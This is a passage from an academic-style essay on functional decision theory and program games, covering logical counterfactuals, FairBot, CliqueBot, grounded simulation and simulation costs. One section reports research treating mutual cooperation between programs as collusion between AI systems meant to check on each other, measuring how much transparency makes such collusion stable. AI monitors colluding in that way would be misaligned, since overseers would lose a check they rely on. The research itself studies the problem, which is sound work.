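Chalmers says that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he did, but it would not be a cognitive system, because it could go through only that one sequence. The recording in the table likewise doesn't run the agent's program, but its move still depends on her function, because an earlier run produced it. If her function had returned "Cooperate" on X, the recording would play "Cooperate". An FDT agent therefore expects 3 for cooperating with the recording and 1 for defecting, as with a duplicate.

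A lookup table lists an output for every possible series of inputs. Chalmers concedes that a big enough table may implement every simple automaton that behaves the same way as the table, a result he finds troubling. His stricter condition should exclude the table, since a list of answers has no parts that work through the program's steps.

For the agent, though, how the table was made matters more than its structure. If someone filled it in by running her program, each entry records one of the program's outputs. If someone filled it in by tossing coins, the entry for X still reads "Defect", but supposing a different output for her function gives her no reason to think the coins would have landed differently. This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky and Soares, who define subjunctive dependence in terms of two systems computing the same function. In mathematics a function is only a pairing of inputs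 with outputs, and the coin-tossed table has the right pairs. They need a narrower sense of "compute" to exclude that table.

If random motion assembled a brain with exactly the agent's structure, that brain would meet Chalmers's stricter condition, which concerns how the parts interact and not where they came from. FDT doesn't require a common origin either. It can count the accidental brain as running the agent's program, but not the accidental table, because one can confirm that the brain matches the agent by comparing their structures, without working out what either will do. To confirm that the table matches, someone has to compute the agent's output and check it against the entry, and Yudkowsky's rule about outputs already computed then rules out a link between the table and the agent.

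Accidental copies are so improbable that an agent can usually ignore them. The probability that random bits match a particular 1,000-bit program is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. An agent who can't see her opponent, and thinks it is either such a copy or a sheet marked "Defect", should therefore defect. Once she has read the opponent's code and found that it matches her own, the improbability no longer settles what she should do. Readers of the *Lucky Omega Problem* disagreed about whether she should then go by the original odds or by what she has read.

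### Two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the problem of labels against FDT. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If a minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. But if people in the foreign country write a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

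MacAskill thinks no further fact determines which of these descriptions is correct. There are two physical processes, and people can interpret their displays either way. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

A commenter on the essay replied with the example of a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" when the agent outputs "two boxes". The difference in language doesn't matter, because the problem makes clear that the relevant interpretation is the one that connects the simulation's output to the money.

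This reply also applies to a duplicate whose output wires someone has crossed, so that it plays "Defect" whenever its program returns "Cooperate", and vice versa. If the agent supposes that her function returns "Cooperate", she infers that the opponent defects, so she expects 0. If she supposes "Defect", she infers that it cooperates, so she expects 5. She should defect, whether or not one says that the crossed machine runs "the same algorithm". FDT's recommendation depends on how the opponent's move varies with her output, and a change of notation doesn't affect that. I think this answers the objection about the two calculators.

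MacAskill has another, better argument. Most accounts of computation allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once, under different mappings. Shagrir raises a similar problem for Chalmers. Suppose some part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. When the agent imagined her algorithm giving a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and this would distort her comparison of the outputs.

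Chalmers's stricter condition rules out nearly all such matches, since the economy would need parts that interact as the program's parts do, even on inputs that never occur. If it did have such parts, a defender of FDT would have to accept that it was a copy of the program formed by chance. Abram Demski, who works on related theories and commented on MacAskill's draft, agrees that a satisfactory account should not imply that algorithms are everywhere, and he considers meeting this requirement one of the main obstacles to developing such an account.

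### A predictor that goes by nationality

A predictor can predict an agent's choice without a model of her. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. The predictor runs nothing resembling her algorithm, so FDT treats the link between her choice and the prediction as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill believes that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT.

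Suppose that there are equal numbers of Scots and English, that 90% of Scots and 10% of the English one-box, and that the predictor fills box B for every Scot and nobody else.

With the usual sums in the boxes, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000. But anyone who switched to taking both boxes would gain $1,000, and no choice of boxes makes an English person Scottish. Several commenters accepted two-boxing here for that reason. One added that EDT gives the same advice to an agent who knows her nationality, because an English one-boxer has no chance of the million. (EDT recommends one-boxing to an agent who doesn't know where she comes from.)

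So FDT's advice is defensible, but MacAskill's point about motivation stands. People often defend one-boxing by pointing out that one-boxers end up rich, which is also true in this example. Someone who still two-boxes here must think the riches count only if they depend on the agent's output, and the fact that one-boxers end up rich doesn't by itself support that restriction.

Demski is fairly sympathetic to the objection. He thinks theories like FDT do two-box more often than one would want, and he treats such examples as cases that a future account of logical counterfactuals must handle. He also suggests that nationality might not be entirely independent of the agent's output. Perhaps 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale influences how both they and the agent decide, so if her output were different, theirs might be too.

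Whether this matters depends on how many other Scots one-box. Suppose the predictor fills the box for any nation in which most people one-box, and the 10% of Scots who heard the tale all two-box. If 45% of Scots one-box, the 10% could raise the share to 55% by switching to one-boxing, and every Scot's box would be full. If only 35% one-box, the same switch would raise the share to 45%, and the boxes would stay empty.

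### Recommendations that flip

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can change abruptly for no good reason. Suppose a lesion makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose a person looks at the lesion and puts the money in box B if the lesion will make the agent one-box. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to recommending one-boxing, because someone is now making a prediction. He asks why it should matter that the lesion's influence passes through another agent, who might barely understand what she is doing.

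One commenter, an editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, denied that FDT would switch, because the lesion comes before the agent's decision no matter who looks at it, and the agent's output has no influence on whether she has it. Someone who only checks for a lesion is like the predictor who checks nationality. FDT would switch only if the person checking worked out from the agent's brain how the agent was going to reason, because that person would then be repeating the agent's computation.

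A harder version remains, in which the physical process itself becomes more complicated in tiny steps until it amounts to a predictor. At some step, FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing.

The same commenter pointed out, much as Demski did, that any theory that picks the best option can flip like this. A traveller choosing the cheaper of two hotels may switch when one price rises by a penny. But the hotels cost almost the same at that point, so a mistake would cost her almost nothing. If dependence is all or nothing, FDT's valuations jump. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 just before the crucial step, and one-boxing is better by $999,000 just after it if the predictor is now perfect.

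The reply works better if the agent is uncertain about the dependence. Let r be her probability that the prediction follows her output exactly. If it does not, the box is full with some fixed probability p.

- one box: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − r) × p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when r is above 0.001. If r rises gradually as the process becomes more like a predictor, the advice changes at the point where the two options are worth the same, as with the hotels. This removes the jump from the agent's decision, but it doesn't show at which physical step the dependence begins, or even that there is a fact about this for her to be uncertain about.

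### A relation in the agent's model

Demski answers that there may not need to be such a fact. Bayesians treat the probabilities in a decision problem as the agent's degrees of belief and don't expect to find them in the world itself. Logical counterfactuals could be subjective in the same way. He grants that leaving more things undetermined is still worse.

He also argues that others need facts about computation as much as FDT does. People who think a mind is a kind of computation need these facts to say whether an organism is suffering. At first he claimed that CDT needs logical counterfactuals too, because physics is mathematics. He gave up this argument after a reader replied that one can define causal counterfactuals for a physical system by changing its state at some moment and applying its laws from then on.

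The comparison with probability is weak in one respect. Evidence corrects probabilities, so someone who expects rain every day and never sees any has to change her mind, but it is less clear what would correct a mistaken belief about logical dependence. Demski suggests that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would more easily learn that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent. But he says existing methods for discovering causes would produce this result by accident, since they weren't designed for logical uncertainty. A robot that learned this way might also conclude that it controlled a gene, if the gene always accompanied its choices.

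Demski's view therefore answers the objection that FDT relies on a fact nobody can find. But it also means that two agents with different models could make opposite choices against the same opponent, and FDT would provide no way to determine which of them was wrong.

### The part of a person that decides

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) revived the dispute by arguing that FDT gives almost no advice. The essay considers close relatives of the agent, such as a brother, the next version of an AI model, or a copy with a few small changes. It finds no answer to whether their algorithms would also have returned something else if the agent's had. It concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

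Soares had already replied to this kind of objection by distinguishing a whole person from the part of her that makes a given decision. A predictor might have no idea what picture you would draw if handed a pen, yet easily work out whether you would one-box. The picture depends on your memories and moods, but your choice of boxes may come from a short calculation. Anyone who reasons accurately about the result of that calculation has carried it out in the sense that matters, without simulating the rest of you.

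Soares gives the example of two people in a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely hunt alone. They may both do the same simple calculation and choose the stag. He would say that this shared calculation determines both choices, not that either person controls the other. If they instead had to draw matching pictures that would make a child laugh, they would probably fail, because each drawing would depend on too much else about the person making it.

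The reply works better for people who decide by a simple rule than for people who are still making up their minds. Soares accepts that the decision of someone wavering over Newcomb's problem may depend on much of her personality and the last argument she heard. The part of her that decides is then large, and a predictor would have to model most of it. Another participant in that discussion imagined a predictor who can work out what each decision theory recommends but not which one this person will follow. She gains nothing by becoming a one-boxer in that case, because the predictor can't detect the change.

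Schwarz raises a different problem about shared calculations. When an FDT agent supposes that FDT recommends one-boxing, the supposition covers every FDT agent in history who faces the same problem. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event at a particular time had gone differently, but Schwarz says they have no good model for supposing that a general truth, with no limits of time or place, had been different.

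He also asks what happens to the function's other outputs. Suppose FDT recommends one thing in problem P and another in problem P′. If the agent imagines a different recommendation for P, does the recommendation for P′ stay the same? If it changes too, she might choose badly in P for the sake of a better imagined outcome in P′. The later version of UDT avoids this question for a single program by choosing all its outputs together. It doesn't settle which outputs of other programs, including near-copies, should change.

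### Supposing an output and seeing what follows

The 2026 essay considers an obvious way to fill the gap, which is for the agent to ask how rich she would expect to be if she learned that her algorithm one-boxes. This is an evidential theory, and it repeats the mistake in the smoking lesion problem that FDT was meant to avoid. Suppose the predictor looks only for a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes would suggest that she lacks the gene and that her box is full, so she would one-box.

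Counting only what she learns about other *algorithms* doesn't help. In the essay's example, an algorithm checks for a lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. The agent's decision not to smoke is evidence about this algorithm's output, so she would again refrain for no good reason. The essay concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that doesn't depend on irrelevant traits, such as telling similar jokes, or on how often their decisions match.

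One commenter answered that no such measure is necessary, because an agent who is still deciding can suppose that she produces a given output and see what else she can infer. Yudkowsky gave Drescher a definition that works this way in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

The commenter illustrated this with a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Their programs are the same except that the twin's is written in a language that swaps capital and lowercase letters.

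1. Suppose the agent's program cooperates. A complete record of its run would then end in "Cooperate".
2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record. The result is still a valid run, so the program also cooperates in the blue room.
3. Translating a program into the twin's language never changes what it does, so the twin cooperates.
4. By the same reasoning, if the agent's program defects, so does the twin. She compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

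Step 2 works only if the program treats the two colours alike. If it does, the agent has proved that the moves match without knowing either of them, despite the difference in notation. The test also works for the foreign calculator.

The essay's puzzle about a twin who defects has an answer too. The twin is psychologically identical to the agent until the game starts, and then he defects. It seems that she should defect as well. But then they run the same algorithm, so she should cooperate, and if she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she should defect. The puzzle arises because it uses the moves to decide whether the algorithms are the same. On an account like Chalmers's, whether they are the same depends on how the two systems are built and how they would respond to various inputs, which is settled before either of them moves. If both are deterministic and work properly, and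 the twin defects, she will defect too on the same input, though FDT still tells her to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection. If a difference in their brains or surroundings can lead to different moves, they were not exact duplicates for this decision.

The case where the opponent is the agent's brother is harder, because nobody has a proof about what he will do. If "infer" means "prove", she can infer nothing about his move, and FDT adds nothing to CDT's advice. If it includes inference from statistics, she can also infer things about genes and lesions, and FDT becomes the evidential theory that the essay describes. Yudkowsky suggested using probabilities but didn't say how to exclude inferences about genes.

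Soares's distinction suggests a position between these. Let r now be the probability that the brother's decision comes from the same calculation as the agent's, and suppose that otherwise he cooperates with probability c, whatever she does.

- cooperate: 3r + 3c(1 − r)
- defect: r + (1 + 4c)(1 − r)

She should cooperate when r is above (1 + c)/(3 + c). This threshold is one third if he would otherwise certainly defect, and one half if he would otherwise certainly cooperate. She can't work out r from a long record of matching moves, since a shared upbringing could produce the same record without any shared calculation. To find r, she would have to learn how he decides and know which differences between his reasoning and hers make it a different calculation. FDT's defenders have no general account of which differences do, so the essay's objection still stands for brothers, near-copies and most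 human predictors.

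## Opponents that read the agent's program and respond to it

If an opponent reads the agent's program, one can test whether its move depends on that program by substituting a different one and seeing whether the move changes. The opponent's program need not resemble the agent's, so this case avoids the hard question of how closely a brother's reasoning must resemble the agent's before the two count as doing one calculation. Game theorists have worked out what happens when both players submit programs that read each other, and their main results don't depend on taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

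### Program equilibrium

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined an equilibrium for program games. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could have got more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write the condition for player 1 as

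U₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₁(π₁′, π₂) for every program π₁′,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two programs and U₁ is player 1's payoff from the moves they make. Player 2 has a matching condition.

The right-hand side uses the counterfactual on the program. The text of π₂ stays the same, but π₂ now reads π₁′ and may return a different move. The comparison doesn't require supposing an impossible output, and a causal decision theorist can accept it too.

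Two programs that make the same move are not necessarily an equilibrium. If both always cooperate, either programmer could have submitted a defector and got 5 instead of 3. The same is true of an agent and her duplicate if both cooperate without looking at each other's code. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, because a programmer who switched to a cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. Programs that read each other can make cooperation stable, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

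Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", a result about which payoffs can occur in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it with two conditions. The players must be able to reach the payoffs by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player must get at least her minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to. The programs are also restricted so that they cannot run forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax value is 1, so the theorem allows some lopsided equilibria. Suppose player 1's program always cooperates and player 2's program defects 60% of the time, but each defects for certain if the other's code is not the agreed text. Player 1 then gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and player 2 gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. Player 1 has no reason to switch, because any other program would get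 her at most 1.

### Comparing the text

The programs in that example check whether the opponent's code is exactly what they expect. The simplest program of this type cooperates only with copies of itself:

```
copies_only(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source_code:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

In the 1980s, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can obtain its own code without outside help, since programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

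Suppose one programmer types an extra space at the end of a line. The two texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Neither programmer wanted that, and the space doesn't change the program's purpose.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with opponents whose text is identical to its own. They point out that it can defect even against a program with exactly the same behaviour. One such program contains CliqueBot's text as a constant, cooperates with any opponent that has that text and defects against all others. It makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent, but its own text is different. When the two meet, CliqueBot therefore defects, the other program cooperates, and the other program's programmer gets 0. A programmer could give CliqueBot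 a list of approved texts, but would have to work out beforehand which programs deserve to be on it.

Under the definition used for the four short opponents, CliqueBot responds to the agent's program. But it responds to the program's wording, which makes the game unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense.

### Running the opponent

A program can respond to its opponent's behaviour by running the opponent's program and copying its move. This works for the responsive opponent described earlier because the agent's program never runs another program. If both programs do this, neither ever returns a move.

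Caspar Oesterheld found a way round this in 2019, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the program in a few lines. It sometimes cooperates without looking:

```
grounded(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(my_source_code)
```

When two of these programs meet, each run has a chance ε of returning "Cooperate" immediately. A chain of simulations continues beyond n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, a chain has ten runs on average, and about 1 in 200 chains has more than fifty. Each earlier run copies the result of the run it simulates, so both programs cooperate with probability 1, although there is no fixed limit on how long they take.

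A program that always defects does much worse. With ε = 0.1, the grounded program cooperates with it a tenth of the time. Otherwise, the grounded program runs it, gets "Defect" and defects. The defector's programmer gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, while a cooperator's would get 3.

She might do better by randomising. Suppose her program cooperates with probability x. The grounded program runs it separately, with fresh random numbers, and so cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. Her expected payoff is

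3xy + (1 − x)(5y + 1 − y) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x².

This is 1 + 4ε for constant defection (x = 0) and 3 for constant cooperation (x = 1). It is a downward-opening parabola in x, so it rises from x = 0 to x = 1 as long as its slope at x = 1 is not negative. The slope there is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, so constant cooperation is a best reply when ε is at most 1/3.

Considering only constant defection would give a looser limit of 1/2, since a constant defector earns 1 + 4ε, which exceeds 3 only when ε is above 1/2. But at ε = 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02. Oesterheld's limit is 2/3, for a version of the game in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 instead of 5.

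This method still works when a program contains an extra space or any other change that doesn't affect its behaviour. It also works on opponents whose code is too complicated to analyse. But it can fail when there is a third player. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the number of runs tends to grow at every level and the process may never end.

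Simulating one randomly chosen opponent limits the number of runs, but it can leave a program unable to identify which player is responsible for a defection. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by moving 3 points to the other. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program, which defects. Player 2's program may have defected only because it simulated player 3's program and that program defected.

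Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read one shared list of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and that count sets how many rounds it simulates. It runs all the programs on shortened copies of the list, so each simulated program gets a lower count and the process ends. Such programs can reach every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than her minimax value. Without the shared list, simulation cannot reproduce Tennenholtz's theorem in full, though it still secures cooperation in the three-player example.

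### Proving that the opponent cooperates

Barasz and colleagues study a program that reasons about its opponent's code without running it. They call it FairBot.

```
fair(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(my_source_code) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

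Löb's theorem settles the matter, with a better result than when it led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. By this theorem, PA proves any statement Z for which it proves "if Z has a proof, Z is true". The standard proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, Z is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. PA can check that proof, so PA also proves "L has a proof". Together with L, this gives a proof of Z.
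2. PA can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L has a proof, Z has a proof".
3. By assumption, PA proves "if Z has a proof, Z is true". It therefore proves "if L has a proof, Z is true", which is L.
4. So L does have a proof, and by step 1, Z has one too.

Consider two FairBots, possibly written by different programmers. Let P be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and Q the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

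1. The second FairBot's code shows that if P has a proof, Q is true. The first FairBot's code shows that if Q has a proof, P is true.
2. If "P and Q" has a proof, then P has one and Q has one.
3. So if "P and Q" has a proof, "P and Q" is true. PA can establish this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

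Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots cooperate with each other even when they are written in different programming languages, and that many FairBots with different axioms also cooperate. They also prove that FairBot makes the same move against any two opponents that Peano Arithmetic can show to behave alike. CliqueBot lacks this property. It is a program equilibrium for both players to submit FairBot, because a player who switches to a defector gets 1, and no program can get 5 by exploiting FairBot.

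The outcome depends on FairBot cooperating only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Its mirror image cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent *defects*, and two of these programs defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. Exchanging "Cooperate" and "Defect" throughout one program gives the other. In their proof system, the same exchange turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so either both programs find a proof or neither does. If both did, FairBot would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. So neither finds a proof, FairBot defects, and its mirror image cooperates and gets 0.

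A later variant, from Critch, Dennis and Russell, searches for a proof of the weaker statement "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one. This statement is a material implication, the kind that misled the agent choosing between $5 and $10, but it does no harm here. If the program could prove that it would defect, it could also prove the implication, and would therefore cooperate. So as long as PA proves only truths, the program never proves that it will defect. Whenever it relies on the implication, it cooperates, which makes the "if" part true.

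Oesterheld found that FairBot, the weaker-proof variant and the grounded program all cooperate with one another. The grounded program copies its opponent most of the time, so playing against it is much like playing against a copy of oneself. PA proves that if FairBot cooperates with the grounded program, the grounded program cooperates with FairBot, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. CliqueBot defects against all three programs, and they defect against it, except that the grounded program occasionally cooperates without checking what its opponent does. All three also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so they miss the 2 extra points they would get by defecting.

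A program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate if each searches only proofs up to some large enough length. The limit can matter when one program's move depends on another program's failure to find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that searches for a proof that it faces one particular program, and cooperates if it finds none. It finds none against FairBot, so it cooperates. To predict that move, FairBot needs a proof that the opponent's search fails, and nobody knows whether one exists within FairBot's limit. If one does, both programs cooperate; otherwise FairBot defects even though its opponent cooperates.

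### Who moves first

The programs in all these games move simultaneously, but one program's move can still be settled before the other's. A program that always goes left has its move settled as soon as someone writes it, but a program that responds to its opponent's code has no settled move until it gets that code. The responder is therefore in the position of a second mover, and the program it reads in that of a first mover.

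Being first can be an advantage. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, use this game, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can read the other's code, the column player goes left, which gives her 1 point more than going right whatever the row player does. The row player goes down and gets 2 points, and the column player gets 1. If the row player instead always simulates the column player's program and makes the best reply, the column player can submit a program that goes right. The row player then goes up and gets 1 point, and the column player gets 2. She gains a point because the row player can read her program.

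The counterfactual on the act favours Left here because it holds the row player's move fixed, while the counterfactual on the program favours Right because the row player plays Down against a program that goes left and Up against one that goes right. The row player would have been better off unable to read the program. Her ability to simulate it creates an equilibrium in which she is worse off, even when simulation is free and she may decline to use it.

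In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that reads the agent's program and simply makes the best reply will defect whether the agent cooperates or defects, so being read is not enough to bring about cooperation. FairBot and the grounded program reward cooperation because their programmers committed them to a rule that isn't always a best reply to the opponent's move. When both players submit such programs, each is a first mover because the other's rule responds to it. A chain of grounded programs still has an order, in which the run that cooperates without looking at its opponent comes first and every run above responds to the one below. Two FairBots have no such order, since each derives its proof from both programs' texts at once.

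### Simulation at a price

Reading or running an opponent's program usually takes resources. Kovařík and colleagues let one player simulate the other to learn the other's move before choosing her own, which reduces her payoff by c. They assume that the simulation is always right, even about random choices, that the simulator then makes her best reply, and that the simulated player cannot tell whether she is in a simulation.

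In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 of savings. Bobble chooses whether the assistant will cooperate or steal. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant, there is another equilibrium in which Bobble makes the assistant defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it blindly. In thousands of dollars, Bobble expects 25 from cooperating and 150 × 1/6 = 25 from defecting. Alice expects 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25 whether she simulates or trusts blindly, since the 7 is either the simulation fee or her expected loss from a 7% chance of losing 100. Both do better than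 if Alice walked out, though the equilibrium in which she walks out still exists.

In this equilibrium, Alice simulates 5/6 of the time for any simulation cost c between 0 and 20, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Bobble defects with probability c/100, so lowering the cost makes it defect less often but doesn't change how often Alice simulates.

If simulation has a negative cost, meaning that someone pays the player to do it, she always simulates, and the simulated player becomes a first mover who commits to a single move. If the cost is high enough, she never simulates, and the game is unchanged. Kovařík and colleagues also prove a general result about trust. Suppose that letting the simulated player commit first would give both players more than any equilibrium of the original game, and that whenever the simulator has several best replies, the other player does equally well under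 each. Then for every low enough cost, there is an equilibrium with some simulation that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

The result doesn't extend to every game. In zero-sum games, simulation can only help the simulator. In some other games, it can hurt both sides. Suppose two people could start a business together, and one of them would protect the profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate her choice of password, he will steal the money, so she refuses to join him. Without simulation, they would each have got 100.

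### Watching a simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a device that simulates both players and shows them both the result before they choose. A single simulation does not lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will respond to their moves, so they defect.

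The situation changes if the simulated players also watch a simulation before they choose, and the players in that simulation watch another. To stop this from going on forever, the device runs each simulation with probability p < 1 and otherwise makes the players choose immediately. Only the real players' moves affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether she is real.

Suppose every player cooperates unless she has seen a defection in some simulation. A player who has seen none is real with probability 1 − p. If she is real and defects, she gets 5. If she is simulated and defects, the players above her see this and defect too, so the real payoff is 1. The expected payoff is therefore 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so cooperation is stable when p is at least 1/2. If the device refuses 1% of the time, p is 0.99 and the expected payoff for defecting is only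 1.04.

The paper's main theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game in which each round is followed by another with probability p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The known folk theorems for repeated games carry over, including the unwelcome results that mutual defection is an equilibrium and that a player can extort an unfair share by threatening to defect. If everyone knows that there will be exactly 100 nested simulations, the real players have no reason to cooperate. The players one level down can work that out, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies at every deeper level.

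Here a player cooperates because someone may be watching and may respond. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish this reason from another, that a similar opponent will probably make the same choice as the player. The second argument depends on a controversial view about Newcomb's problem.

### Knowing only part of the code

Most real opponents see less than the whole program. Duclaux and colleagues replace the opponent's code with a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be running. The belief depends on which program the opponent actually submitted. It may assign probability 1 to that program, which gives the ordinary program game, or it may be the same whatever the opponent submitted, in which case it gives no information about the opponent's program.

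A player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with one that makes whatever move she likes while leaving the opponent's belief unchanged. If both players have them and nobody randomises, the moves in a program equilibrium are exactly the moves in an equilibrium of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. If a player's program cooperated in equilibrium, she could swap it for an indistinguishable one that defects. The opponent's program would receive the same input and make the same move, so she would gain 1 or 2 points.

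The opponent's program may respond to a feature of the agent's program, such as the language it is written in. This supports cooperation only if the feature is connected with how the agent's program behaves in this game. Testing a program on sample inputs has the same weakness if the program can distinguish the samples from the actual game and act differently.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information cooperation requires, using eight programs that included FairBot, CooperateBot (which always cooperates) and DefectBot (which always defects). Mutual cooperation represented collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check on each other. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's belief removes. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would have cooperated with had it known their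 code.

When "enough" meant 80% and the beliefs reflected how programs behave, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which programs with higher payoffs spread reached that equilibrium. Requiring only 50% lowered the threshold to 0.14, and requiring certainty raised it to 1. These figures hold for eight particular programs and assume that a proof that another search failed never fits within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

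An opponent's response can also be a matter of degree. In a model from *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses a number, and her probability of cooperating rises with her own number plus γ times the other player's. Both players repeatedly adjust their numbers in whichever direction increases their own payoff. Suppose both start near a 50% chance of cooperating. With the payoffs used here, a small increase in a player's own probability of cooperating loses her 1.5 points per unit, and a small increase in the other player's gains her 3.5. Raising her number increases the other player's probability by γ times as much as her own, so it increases her payoff when 3.5γ exceeds 1.5, or γ is above 3/7. Below that value, both players drift towards defection. Todorov and colleagues also let a small neural network learn how strongly each player should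 respond to the other. It reached cooperation when it started above the threshold, but did not reliably do so when it started with no response at all.

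## How an agent can test whether its opponent responds

An agent may not have her opponent's code, or may be unable to analyse it. Suppose she has only a record of past games in which the opponent's move always matched hers.

### What a run of matches shows

Suppose X differs slightly from game to game, perhaps because it includes the game's number, and the agent's program cooperates in about half the games with no obvious pattern. An opponent whose moves are unrelated to hers then matches her move with probability 1/2 in each game, while a duplicate or a responsive opponent always matches it. If the games are independent, k matches in a row multiply the odds against chance by 2ᵏ. An agent who initially thought chance 1,000 times more likely would reach about even odds after ten matches and about 1,000 to 1 against chance after twenty.

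The calculation fails if her program always makes the same move. If it always defects, a sheet marked "Defect" will match it in every game, so she would learn nothing from a thousand matches.

She also can't learn from matches whether she faces a duplicate or a responsive opponent. Both match her with certainty, so the odds between them never change. Playing the other move once as an experiment doesn't help, because whatever led her program to experiment is part of its code. The duplicate has the same code, so it experiments in the same game. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because a duplicate with its own coin matches her only half the time, and so does an opponent that runs her program with a fresh coin.

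To test whether an opponent responds to an agent's program or only runs a duplicate of it, someone has to replace the agent's program. If an organiser substitutes a program that makes the opposite move in the next game, a duplicate will still make its old move, which no longer matches, while a responsive opponent will make the same move as the replacement. If those are the only two possibilities, one game is enough to tell them apart.

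### Shared structure and a common past

Long matches do call for some explanation. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, give a principle for when two individual objects, such as two texts, are too alike for coincidence. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The information that x and y share is

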